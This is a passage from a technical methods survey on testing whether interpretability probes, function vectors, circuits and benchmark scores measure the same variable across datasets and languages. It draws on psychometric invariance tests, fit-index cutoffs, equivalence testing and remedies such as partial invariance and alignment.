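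They also edited the strategy, for example from recursion to a loop. When the edit came from Haskell, whose style is very different, the resulting Java program used a loop-like construction that resembled Haskell more than the model's usual Java. So the step from one strategy to the other isn't quite the same in every language, which violates equal loadings.

A further experiment shows how the choice of location affects the result. Christensen and colleagues trained two small networks on artificial data in which several "languages" share the same functions. One network could look back only eight tokens, while the other could look back over the whole text. Both networks predicted the data equally well, but edits that changed both function and language succeeded in 99% of trials in the first and 9% in the second. Even with the correct prompt, the second network succeeded in only 8% of trials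 once its access to that prompt was blocked, so the edited tokens evidently held little of the information. This network could still have stored a shared variable elsewhere.

### Vectors that change with the format

Other studies used prompts that give a few examples, such as hot → cold and big → small, and leave the model to continue the pattern. A function vector summarises such a task. Researchers find the attention heads that matter by scrambling the examples, inserting a head's average output from intact prompts and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rises. They then add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects to get the function vector.

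*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors depend on the prompt's format. It used seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and causes, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors for different concepts in the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama-3.1-70B.

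Different offsets could produce this result. Suppose the average vectors in two formats are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), and the third coordinate is 3 for antonyms and −3 for plurals in both. The two antonym vectors, (10, 0, 3) and (0, 10, 3), have a cosine of only 0.08, while antonyms and plurals in the same format have a cosine of 0.83. Yet each concept changes the vector in the same way in both formats, which subtracting each format's mean would reveal. Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors without this subtraction, so we can't tell from their cosines whether the formats have different offsets or represent the concepts in different directions.

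Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar when two prompts shared a concept, even if their formats differed. The sum of these heads' outputs is a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top twenty heads found this way included at most four of the top twenty found by the method for function vectors. When the researchers moved activations from one format to another, the heads behind the function vectors still had the largest effects.

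To compare the vectors' effects, they added each one to prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. For the word "salty", the unaltered model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which continuation's probability rose the most when each antonym vector was added, and by how many percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
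|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple choice also encodes the format, since answers in that format start with a bracket. In general, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Some of the concept vectors' stability follows from how the researchers chose the heads, but that can't explain all of it because the steering prompts were new. Subtracting each format's average function vector before steering is an untested alternative that might remove the bracket and keep the antonym.

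In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) drew the stronger conclusion that models represent a template for the output instead of an abstract task. They inserted activations from prompts for one task into prompts for another and checked whether the model switched tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the activation at a single token never worked, even at positions where a probe identified the task perfectly. Replacing the activations at all the example answers worked in 94% of trials for one pair of tasks, but only 7 of 56 pairs reached 50%, and the average was 16.7%.

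These 56 pairs combine eight tasks, such as capitalising a word and naming its opposite, so the low average doesn't show that one variable differs between datasets. The pairs that use the same operation in different formats are more relevant. Transfer was 0% between answers like "CAT" and "CAT.", and between "5" and "five", but 90% between "word word" and "word, word". These figures come from small samples.

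Even the 0% results don't show that the operation depends on the format. Cheng and Zhang counted a transfer only if the output was correct for the donor's task. When donor and recipient both capitalise a word, the transfer can change only the full stop. A model that kept writing "CAT." would score 0%, even if it represented capitalisation identically in both prompts. In a better test, the donor would capitalise words and the recipient would give a word's first letter followed by a full stop. If the operation moves separately from the format, the answer should be "CAT.", which neither prompt would produce on its own.

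### Circuits across versions of a task

Researchers can also test whether the same components do the work in two datasets. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. In the task with Mary and John, for example, some variants have three people instead of two. For each variant they selected the 5% of a model's connections that mattered most. They then tested whether this circuit worked on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

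| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The task with boxes accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A prompt might describe a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

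Transfer in only one direction could mean that one circuit includes everything the other needs and more, or that the circuits only partly overlap. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than chance variation as a failure, so the 86 pairs include both small and large losses. Even for pairs that failed in both directions, the median overlap implies that about 62% of each circuit's connections were also in the other, compared with about 70% for pairs that transferred both ways.

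A circuit that works in both datasets is evidence for the configural rung at most, since the same connections could carry values with different units or offsets. If the researcher found the circuit in pooled data, it may not be evidence even for that. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from a mix of addition problems and questions about boxes, and, like a joint probe, it combined two mechanisms. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Only 28% of the joint circuit's connections appeared in both separate circuits.

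### The objection from flexible maps

Every interchange intervention depends on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. So far the maps have been linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, practically any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer has activations that produce every possible output. In effect, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do and write an activation that produces the required answer, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

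They found such maps in experiments on the task with Mary and John, using an algorithm whose variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task.

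Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this trivial success, but it assumes that networks represent variables linearly. A linear map will miss a variable that a network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

Testing the map on new data partly solves this problem. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. The new data must differ in kind from the training data, because the random networks reached 100% on unseen test examples that were built in the same way as the training examples. A researcher should therefore fit a restricted map on some datasets and apply it unchanged to others. A map that has only memorised how to handle one kind of prompt should fail on another.

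*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) measures abstraction error across environments as well as interventions. For linear maps, the error is the mismatch between the result of intervening on the detailed model and then translating to the abstract model, and the result of translating first and then intervening.

The amount of refitting that a map needs in a new dataset corresponds to a rung of the ladder:

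| What the researcher refits | What success then supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Scalar invariance |
| The mean activation | Metric invariance |
| The mean activation and one scale factor | Configural invariance |
| The directions | A usable variable in the new dataset, but not a shared one |

The mean can be used without labels if the variable has the same average in both datasets. These conclusions also depend on a sensitive measure of success, because transplanting "true" or "false" can give the correct answer even when the unit or offset is moderately wrong. Finally, they depend on the same procedure failing on a network with random weights.

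A successful transplant may still change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. One safeguard is to check outputs that should stay the same. In RAVEL, a test that Muratore and Mathis used, replacing a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. Methods that do well on multiple-choice questions do worse on this test. For continents in Gemma-2-2B, distributed alignment search scored 85% at its best layer, while a random subspace scored 62%.

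## Deciding from data

Even if two groups have exactly the same loadings, the estimates from a finite sample will differ a little. Researchers therefore need a rule for how much worse a model may fit once they force its parameters to be equal. The traditional rule compares two nested models, where one is the other with extra equalities added:

Δχ² = χ² with the equalities − χ² without them.

If the equalities hold and the looser model is correct, Δχ² averages about the number of degrees of freedom the step adds. The metric step in the four-indicator test adds 3, so a Δχ² of 3 is unremarkable. Under these conditions, Δχ² exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time.

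A real difference in loadings raises Δχ² in proportion to the sample size, so in a large enough sample even a trivial difference is significant. Many researchers therefore prefer indices that describe the size of the misfit. The two most relevant here start from the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom, δ = max(χ² − df, 0):

CFI = 1 − δ_model / δ_baseline

RMSEA = √(Gδ / (df(N − G)))

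The baseline model assumes that the indicators are unrelated. G is the number of groups, and N is the total number of cases. RMSEA is the root mean square error of approximation, and 0 is a perfect fit. By convention, a rung passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning* (Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 126 articles in which researchers decided 34% of invariance tests by such indices alone and 17% by chi-square alone.

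### Reading one published result

In their second study, on confidence with information technology, Cipriani and colleagues also tested invariance within the simulated data, between the 153 men and 178 women the model impersonated.

| Model | χ² | df | Excess | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114 | 520 | 594 | 0.954 |
| Metric | 1,151 | 539 | 612 | 0.953 |
| Scalar | 1,424 | 558 | 866 | 0.932 |
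| Strict | 1,455 | 583 | 872 | 0.931 |

The first CFI implies a baseline excess of about 12,900, since 1 − 594/12,900 is 0.954. Equal loadings add 18 to the excess, so the CFI barely changes. Equal intercepts add another 254 and lower the CFI by 0.021, twice the customary limit. Simulated men and women with the same level of confidence therefore seem to answer some questions differently, and a gap between their average scores could come from those questions.

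Cipriani and colleagues nevertheless count the hypothesis of invariance between the sexes as supported, and they describe the invariance as full in their abstract. But scalar invariance fails by the limit they set. The small change in fit at the final step doesn't alter this, because the strict model still contains the equal intercepts that worsened the fit.

Other criteria would lead to different conclusions from the same data. At the metric step, chi-square increases by about 37 for 19 degrees of freedom, which would be significant (p of about 0.008), although subtracting the study's adjusted chi-squares gives only an approximate test. At the scalar step, the RMSEA, recomputed from the table, rises from 0.083 to 0.097, and this increase of 0.014 is just within the limit for that criterion.

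Such conflicts are common. *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) uses simulated survey answers from 400 workers in each of seven European regions. The chi-square test decisively rejects equal loadings (140 on 60 degrees of freedom), but the CFI falls by only 0.005. Adding equal intercepts lowers the CFI by 0.028 but raises the RMSEA by only 0.009, so the CFI rejects equal intercepts and the RMSEA doesn't.

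### Where the limits come from

The 0.01 limit comes from Cheung and Rensvold, who compared 20 indices in two-group simulations in 2002. Jorgensen and colleagues explain that Cheung and Rensvold considered only false alarms, and set the limit at the 99th percentile of the changes that appear when invariance holds. The limit was therefore not meant to guarantee that a measure that passes has only a small bias. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that were not invariant and arrived at a stricter limit of 0.002.

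Chen (2007) also simulated violations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. Cipriani and colleagues cite Chen for limits of 0.010 on the CFI and 0.015 on the RMSEA. Jorgensen and colleagues give Chen's general CFI limit as 0.005, with an RMSEA limit between 0.005 and 0.015 that depends on the samples and the level of invariance being tested. Readers therefore can't tell which limits a researcher used if the paper says only "we followed Chen".

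Jorgensen and colleagues checked all three CFI limits on simulated data. To keep false alarms below about 5%, the limit of 0.01 needed around 200 cases per group, 0.005 needed 400 and 0.002 needed 800. They also simulated real violations, in which a quarter of the indicators had different loadings in the two groups:

| Difference in loadings | True fall in CFI | Chance that Δχ² detects it, 100 per group | 400 per group |
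|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 32% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.019 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.032 | 89% | 100% |

With a limit of 0.01, a larger sample makes it harder to detect a difference of 0.2. The true fall is 0.008, which is below the limit, and as the sample grows, the observed fall is more reliably close to 0.008 and so passes more often.

The limits may not hold for data from language models. Benchmark answers are right or wrong, whereas the original simulations used continuous scores. In *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023) simulated a test of 40 right-or-wrong items and made four or eight of them harder or easier in one group, enough to shift the expected total by half a point at some level of ability. The CFI usually fell by 0.003 or less, so the 0.01 rule usually missed the bias.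 Half a point out of 40 is 1.25 percentage points, which may not matter in a survey but could change the order of models on a leaderboard.

In Khademi and colleagues' results, the fall in CFI shrank as the biased items became more discriminating. The formula also suggests that the same added misfit lowers the CFI by less when indicators are strongly related, because they increase the baseline excess. With twice the baseline excess, the misfit of 254 added by the scalar step in Cipriani and colleagues' data would have lowered the CFI by only 0.010. Language models differ widely in ability, which makes benchmark items strongly related, so a limit of 0.01 may be especially lenient for benchmark data.

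Chen found that a violation changes the fit indices less when the groups are unequal in size, as collections of prompts often are. Chen also found that when the faulty loadings all differ in the same direction, adding more faulty indicators doesn't always change the fit more. Klößner and Klopp's result suggests this is because there is no misfit left to detect once every loading has shrunk by the same proportion.

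### Cut-offs for the case at hand

Instead of borrowing a limit, a researcher can find out how much the fit changes by chance in the data at hand. Jorgensen and colleagues do this by shuffling the group labels:

1. Fit the two models to the real data and record the change in fit.
2. Deal the group labels out again at random among the cases, which removes any systematic difference between the groups.
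3. Fit both models again and record the change.
4. Repeat the shuffle, say 1,000 times.
5. Reject the rung if fewer than 5% of the shuffled changes are as bad as the real one.

For the configural rung, the researcher records the fit of a single model. This separates two questions that the chi-square test combines, whether the model is exactly right and whether it is equally right in every group. Jorgensen and colleagues illustrate the difference with answers about creationism and intelligent design from 552 students on three university courses. The chi-square test rejected the configural model (444 on 159 degrees of freedom), but the model fitted at least as badly in 54% of the shuffles. The model was imperfect, but there was no sign that it was worse on one course than on another. At the metric rung, the CFI fell by 0.009, which is within the usual limit, but a fall that large was very rare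 in the shuffled data (p = 0.001).

Passing a test of configural invariance can still be weak evidence for it. In one simulation, an indicator had a strong second loading in only one group, and the shuffling test needed about 800 cases per group to detect this reliably. The shuffling test also becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, just as chi-square does, so it can still flag trivial differences in large samples.

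*Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* derives limits on the CFI and RMSEA by simulating data with the characteristics of the researcher's own model and sample. These limits are better than a universal one, provided the simulation resembles the data. If the sample is a hundred related language models, for example, a simulation that treats them as independent will produce unsuitable limits.

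### The size of a violation

Jorgensen and colleagues mention two measures of how much a violation matters, which none of these decisions shows. One is the share of the gap between groups on an indicator that comes from that indicator's intercept. The other estimates how much a group's mean on the abstract variable would change if the researcher dropped a particular equality.

In the invented test, the fourth indicator has a loading of 0.6 and an intercept 0.4 higher in group B. If B is also truly 0.5 units higher on the abstract variable, the gap on that indicator is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, and 57% of it comes from the intercept difference. On the average of all four indicators, the gap is 0.5, of which the intercept difference contributes 0.1, or 20%. That bias is acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know which group is higher, but probably not to one who wants to know by how much.

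For a fixed probe, the quantities to report are the ratio of the two datasets' gains and the difference between their offsets. The offset difference is easiest to judge as a change in error rate. In the earlier table of probe scores, dataset A had a false alarm rate of 2.3% at a threshold of 1, with noise of 0.5. Raising the offset by 0.18 would increase that rate to 5%.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

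An ordinary significance test assumes equality and rejects it only if the data contradict it, which small or noisy samples rarely do. In the simulations above, tests with 100 cases per group missed a 0.2 difference in loadings 68% of the time. Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, add that an undetected violation also affects the next test in the sequence, which assumes that the equality tested before it holds. Yuan and Chan argue that the usual sequence of tests therefore controls neither false alarms nor missed violations.

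An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the misfit is larger than a margin the researcher can tolerate, and accepts the rung only if the data contradict that. Jiang and colleagues express the margin as an RMSEA and convert it into an amount of misfit,

ε = df × RMSEA² / G,

where df is the number of degrees of freedom that the step adds. They then work out how Δχ² would vary if the true misfit were exactly ε. This is a non-central chi-square distribution with non-centrality (N − G)ε. If the observed Δχ² is below its fifth percentile, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the misfit is within the margin.

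For the metric step of the four-indicator test, with two groups and a margin of 0.08, ε is 0.0096. The next table shows both tests applied to two invented results.

| Cases per group | Observed Δχ² | Ordinary test rejects above | Equivalence test accepts below | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.81 | 0.65 | No significant difference, but no evidence of equivalence |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 7.81 | 9.1 | A significant difference, but within the margin |

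The equivalence test needs large samples. If the loadings are exactly equal, Δχ² would fall below 0.65 only about 12% of the time with 100 cases per group, but below 9.1 about 97% of the time with 1,000. *Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance* (2020) found that, of the methods it compared, only the equivalence test kept its error rate below the stated level, but that this test needed larger samples or a margin wider than an RMSEA of 0.05.

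An RMSEA is also an awkward way to state how large a difference one can tolerate, because the RMSEA for a given loading difference depends on the design. In Jorgensen and colleagues' design, loading differences of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to RMSEAs of about 0.045 and 0.089, so a margin of 0.08 would allow a difference of nearly 0.2.

With a fixed probe and labelled data, the researcher can set the margin on the offset directly. If 5% is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the margin in the example above is 0.18. The data show equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.18 and 0.18. An interval from 0.05 to 0.15 therefore shows equivalence even though it excludes zero, while one from −0.2 to 0.4 doesn't because it extends beyond the margin.

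### Few models, many coordinates and uncertain labels

Benchmark studies usually have too few models for a factor analysis of individual items. Cipriani and colleagues cite a guideline of ten respondents per question, and *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2017) had more than twenty. For the 250 problems of MGSM, these ratios would require 2,500 to 5,000 language models, but Dhar and colleagues had 102. With fewer models than items, the observed covariance matrix is singular and the usual chi-square can't be computed. Summing the items into, say, ten part scores makes the analysis possible, but an item that became harder can then cancel one that became easier.

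Even 102 overstates the amount of information if many of the models are related. Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at 0.5. The average of all 100 scores is then about as precise as an average of 18 unrelated models. A test that assumes 100 independent cases will produce too many false positives. Simulated respondents are a more extreme case, since every answer comes from the same network. Cipriani and colleagues themselves warn that treating randomness in the network's output as differences between people may be a category error that undermines standard tests.

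Activation data have the opposite problem. Inputs are easy to obtain, but testing every coordinate in a layer of 4,096 at the 5% level would flag about 205 of them even if none differed. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests prevents this, as does repeatedly shuffling the dataset labels and recording only the largest difference each time. Jorgensen and colleagues expected the second method to detect more, but the two performed almost identically in their much smaller simulations.

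Noise across many coordinates also makes directions look less alike than they are. Suppose true and false statements differ by a vector of length 4, and each of the 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher estimates the truth direction by averaging 500 statements of each kind, two samples from the same dataset would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.49. Real noise is concentrated in fewer dimensions, so the figure will vary, but a cosine between datasets means little unless it is compared with the cosine between samples from the same dataset.

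Finally, another model often supplies the labels, and it may make more mistakes in one dataset than in another. Suppose two balanced datasets both have an offset of 0 and a gain of 2, and the labelling model gets 5% of each class wrong in the first and 20% in the second. Each labelled class then includes some examples of the other, so the apparent gains are 1.8 and 1.2 and the apparent offsets are 0.1 and 0.4. The metric and scalar rungs both seem to fail, although the probe works identically in both datasets. Having people check a random sample from each dataset would reveal the different error rates. If the labelling model is related to the one under study, the results may also be falsely reassuring, because both models may make the same mistakes.

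### A protocol

The steps below are for a fixed probe and several labelled datasets. They combine the psychometric methods with the precautions that activation data need.

1. Write down the variable, the groups, the intended use and the margin before looking at the results. The use determines the highest rung required. This prevents the false reassurance of choosing a definition or a margin that the data happen to satisfy. Stating assumptions in this way is unusual in interpretability. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, which they had picked deliberately, and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

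2. Choose the layer and the direction on datasets that play no part in the test. A researcher who searches 32 layers for the one where the offsets agree best will find some agreement by luck, which is false reassurance. A direction from one of the tested datasets can produce a false alarm instead, by making that dataset's unit look larger.

3. Split each dataset in half and measure how well one half agrees with the other. This ceiling prevents a false alarm, because noise limits agreement even when nothing differs. The two comparisons must use equal amounts of data. Dhar and colleagues' correlation of 0.61 for discrimination came from half the models on each side. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), suggests a ceiling of about 0.76 for the full set, so the gap to the 0.10 between languages is even wider than it looked. Statements built from the same template should stay in the same half,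 since near-copies would raise the ceiling and make sound transfers look like failures.

4. Shuffle the dataset labels to see how large a difference chance produces. Shuffle them separately among the positives and the negatives, or a dataset with more true statements will seem to have a different zero point. If statements from one template resemble each other, move whole templates, and for benchmark data move whole families of models. Otherwise the shuffled differences will be too small and will cause false alarms. With only four templates in each of two datasets, there are just 70 ways to divide them, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/70.

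5. Test the rungs in order. Check first that the direction ranks examples correctly in every dataset, then compare the gains, and only then the offsets. Comparing offsets when the gains differ can raise a false alarm or hide a real shift. Whether anything can be saved after a failure is a separate question.

6. Report the size of each violation with a confidence interval, in terms of the intended use. For example, an offset of 0.15 raises the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 4.5%. In a large sample this prevents a false alarm over a trivial difference, and in a small one the width of the interval prevents readers from mistaking a lack of data for equality.

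## When invariance holds only in part

Tests of invariance usually fail when a study covers many groups, as *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2016) notes. It may still be possible to compare the groups, because most of a measure may work the same way in all of them. Psychometricians have several ways to use that part of the measure, and each depends on an assumption about the pattern of differences in how the measure works across groups.

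### Statistical remedies

In the earlier invented test with loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the fourth intercept is 0.4 higher in group B, and the groups are equal on the abstract variable.

**Partial invariance**, which Byrne and colleagues proposed in 1989, keeps most of the equalities and drops the few that fit badly. Here the researcher would let the fourth intercept differ between the groups. The other three indicators then fix the zero point, and the estimated difference between the group means is 0, which is correct. To decide which equality to drop, researchers usually look at how much the fit would improve without it. Byrne and colleagues suggested that two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few later studies found this insufficient, while a detailed simulation found that it works under various conditions. The method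 assumes that the violations are few and that the remaining equalities hold.

**Approximate invariance** allows every indicator to differ slightly between groups. The researcher assumes that each difference is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance chosen in advance. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend this method for many groups with many small differences that cancel out. A single large difference distorts the results. In a large sample from the invented test, the method would put B's mean 0.09 higher than A's. It would estimate the fourth intercept's shift as 0.35 instead of 0.4, and it would show false shifts of −0.09, −0.07 and −0.07 in the three intercepts that didn't shift.

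**Alignment**, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the search for a partly invariant solution. It starts from the configural model, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every group. Let λ⁰ and τ⁰ be the loadings and intercepts from that model. The researcher can give group g any other mean α_g and variance ψ_g without changing the fit, as long as the loading and intercept of each indicator p change to match:

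λ_pg = λ⁰_pg / √ψ_g and τ_pg = τ⁰_pg − α_g λ⁰_pg / √ψ_g.

With the first group's scale fixed, alignment chooses the means and variances that minimise the loss

F = Σ_p Σ_{g<h} w_gh [f(λ_pg − λ_ph) + f(τ_pg − τ_ph)],

where f(x) = (x² + ε)^¼ and w_gh = √(N_g N_h).

The loss sums a penalty for every difference in loadings and intercepts, over all indicators and all pairs of groups, with more weight for larger groups. A small constant ε, for example 0.01, keeps the function smooth at zero. Ignoring ε, the penalty is the square root of the absolute difference. One difference of 0.4 therefore adds a penalty of 0.63, while four differences of 0.1 add a total of 1.26, so the lowest loss tends to come from a few large differences and many tiny ones.

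The next table applies this to the intercepts of the invented test, leaving out ε and the weights. The last column sums squares instead of square roots, as approximate invariance in effect does.

| B's mean, with A's at 0 | Remaining intercept differences | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.09 | −0.09, −0.07, −0.07, 0.35 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
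| 0.67 | −0.67, −0.53, −0.53, 0 | 2.28 | 1.01 |

Alignment gives 0, approximate invariance gives 0.09, and using the fourth indicator as the anchor would give 0.67. All three values fit the data equally well, so Wallin and Huang warn against treating these methods as interchangeable.

Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that alignment works if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, though it has also worked with half of them differing. Its success depends on whether the true pattern of differences is also the simplest description of the data. For example, if a translation made the first three indicators easier by half their loadings and left the fourth unchanged, alignment would instead report that B was 0.5 higher and that the fourth indicator had become harder.

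### The anchor problem

As in the earlier five-item example, the data only show how the indicators moved relative to one another, so every remedy requires an assumption about which ones stayed the same. Suppose B's averages on the four indicators exceed A's by 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first two indicators are the anchors, the groups are equal on the abstract variable and the last two intercepts are higher in B. If the last two are the anchors, B is 0.5 higher on the abstract variable and its first two intercepts are lower by 0.5 and 0.4.

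Alignment would select the first account because its loss is lower (1.18 against 1.34). The loss is lower only because the indicators that moved in that account have smaller loadings, and the size of the loadings is not evidence of what happened.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses 40 prompts as anchors to compare models' safety across languages. Its method for choosing anchors is partly circular, like Dhar and colleagues', so the researchers tested how often it picked biased prompts in simulated data where they knew which ones were biased. When the biases were balanced, at most 4.2% of the chosen anchors were biased, even if half of all the prompts were. When the biases all went the same way, the selection got worse once 40% of the prompts were biased, and at 50% it favoured biased prompts over sound ones. In a third, more realistic condition, it always did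 better than choosing at random.

Translation could plausibly cause a one-sided bias, since a clumsy translator is more likely to make problems harder than easier. Evidence other than the scores can help the evaluator choose anchors. For a mathematics benchmark, the evaluator could include sums written only in digits, which need no translation. This still assumes the surrounding instructions work equally well in every language, but others can examine that assumption without knowing the scores.

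### Remedies for probes and benchmarks

If a probe ranks examples well in every dataset and only its zero point shifts, the simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each dataset. This would help with the false alarms on real users' prompts described earlier. Setting the thresholds requires labelled examples from every dataset, so the remedy doesn't help on a new one.

Using a separate threshold for each dataset can also hide a true difference between them. Suppose harmless prompts have an average riskiness of 2 in a curated dataset and 3 among real users, and that the probe measures both correctly, with a standard deviation of 1. A 5% false alarm rate then requires thresholds of 3.64 and 4.64. A request that scores 4 raises an alarm in the first dataset but not in the second, although it is equally risky in both.

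Sočan cites a theorem by Millsap that measurement invariance and equal predictions from equal scores can both hold only under restrictive conditions. So if a researcher calibrates the scores so that 0.8 means the same chance of harm in every dataset, equally harmful requests will usually get different scores in different datasets.

For benchmarks, an evaluator can drop the unstable items or keep them and estimate a separate difficulty in each language. Dropping them is easier to explain, but it can change what the test measures. The most stable items may be the ones with the least text, and a score based on them would leave out much of what "reasoning in Swahili" involves. Estimating separate difficulties keeps all the items, but comparisons of ability then depend on the anchors. Similarly, an evaluator can restrict a probe to the activation coordinates that behave alike in every dataset,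 or correct the probe's unit and offset in each one.

When a single direction fails because the label covers several variables, the researcher can split the label. "Deception" might become bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, each with its own probe. Someone then has to choose which probe to apply to a new conversation, or run them all and accept more false alarms. Five independent probes that each flag 1% of honest conversations would together flag 4.9%.

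The table shows which of the four uses of a shared variable survive each remedy.

| Remedy | Pooling | Comparing averages | One threshold | Reusing an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each dataset | Yes, for ranking within datasets | No | No | Yes, if the units are equal |
| Dropping unstable items or coordinates | Yes | Yes, on a narrower variable | Yes, if the noise is similar | Yes, if the network uses the remaining coordinates |
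| Modelling the differences | Yes, after correction | Yes, if the anchors are sound | Only on corrected scores | Only with a dose adjusted to each dataset |
| Splitting the variable | Within each part | Within each part | Within each part | Within each part |

### The dispute over whether invariance is needed

Sühr and colleagues call invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations, and most psychometricians agree. The best argument for this view is that without invariance, the choice of questions can determine which population scores higher. If group B appears half a unit higher than group A on some questions and half a unit lower on others, the group that comes out ahead will depend on which kind of question the test has more of.

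Robitzsch and Lüdtke deny that invariance is a prerequisite for comparing groups. They point out that an average can be meaningful even when its parts differ. Researchers report a treatment's average effect although it helps some people more than others, and they can likewise report the average difference between countries on a questionnaire although the difference varies from question to question. They also find the idea of a "true difference" circular, because nobody can observe the abstract variable apart from its indicators. On this view, 0, 0.09 and 0.67 in the earlier table are answers to three different research questions, and statistics can't determine which one to ask.

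One objection to partial invariance is that, with more than two groups, a comparison of Poland with Germany may depend on different questions from a comparison of Poland with Austria. The same would happen if an evaluator dropped one set of problems when comparing Swahili with English and another set when comparing Telugu with English. A question that behaves differently in one country may also be essential to the concept, so removing it would make the test less valid.

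Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest counting disagreement between the indicators as extra uncertainty. In the invented test, the four indicators imply differences of 0, 0, 0 and 0.67 when each is used alone. Treating them as a sample from many possible indicators gives an average difference of 0.17 with a standard error of 0.17. This is a sensible way to report a benchmark result, since a benchmark's items are usually a sample of the problems someone could have written. But if a translation made most of the problems harder, the average would be wrong and the standard error wouldn't show it.

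Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, object on different grounds. They attribute much of the non-invariance in international surveys to the arithmetic of closed scales. When a country's average is near the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the relations between questions change even if people understand the questions the same way. Benchmarks have this problem too, as do the indicators with S-shaped curves that Meredith described. The variance of a right-or-wrong item is 0.25 when half the models solve it but about 0.02 when 98% do.

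Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already exist. Item response models play the same role for right-or-wrong answers. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to avoid linear tests on raw scores, but not to stop testing. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that gaps between group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. This proof doesn't rule out mistranslation as another cause in a particular dataset.

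The two sides also disagree about replacing the tests. Welzel and colleagues would judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts, and find that non-invariance does not affect these relations. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, accept that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they too reject giving the expected relations priority over invariance tests.

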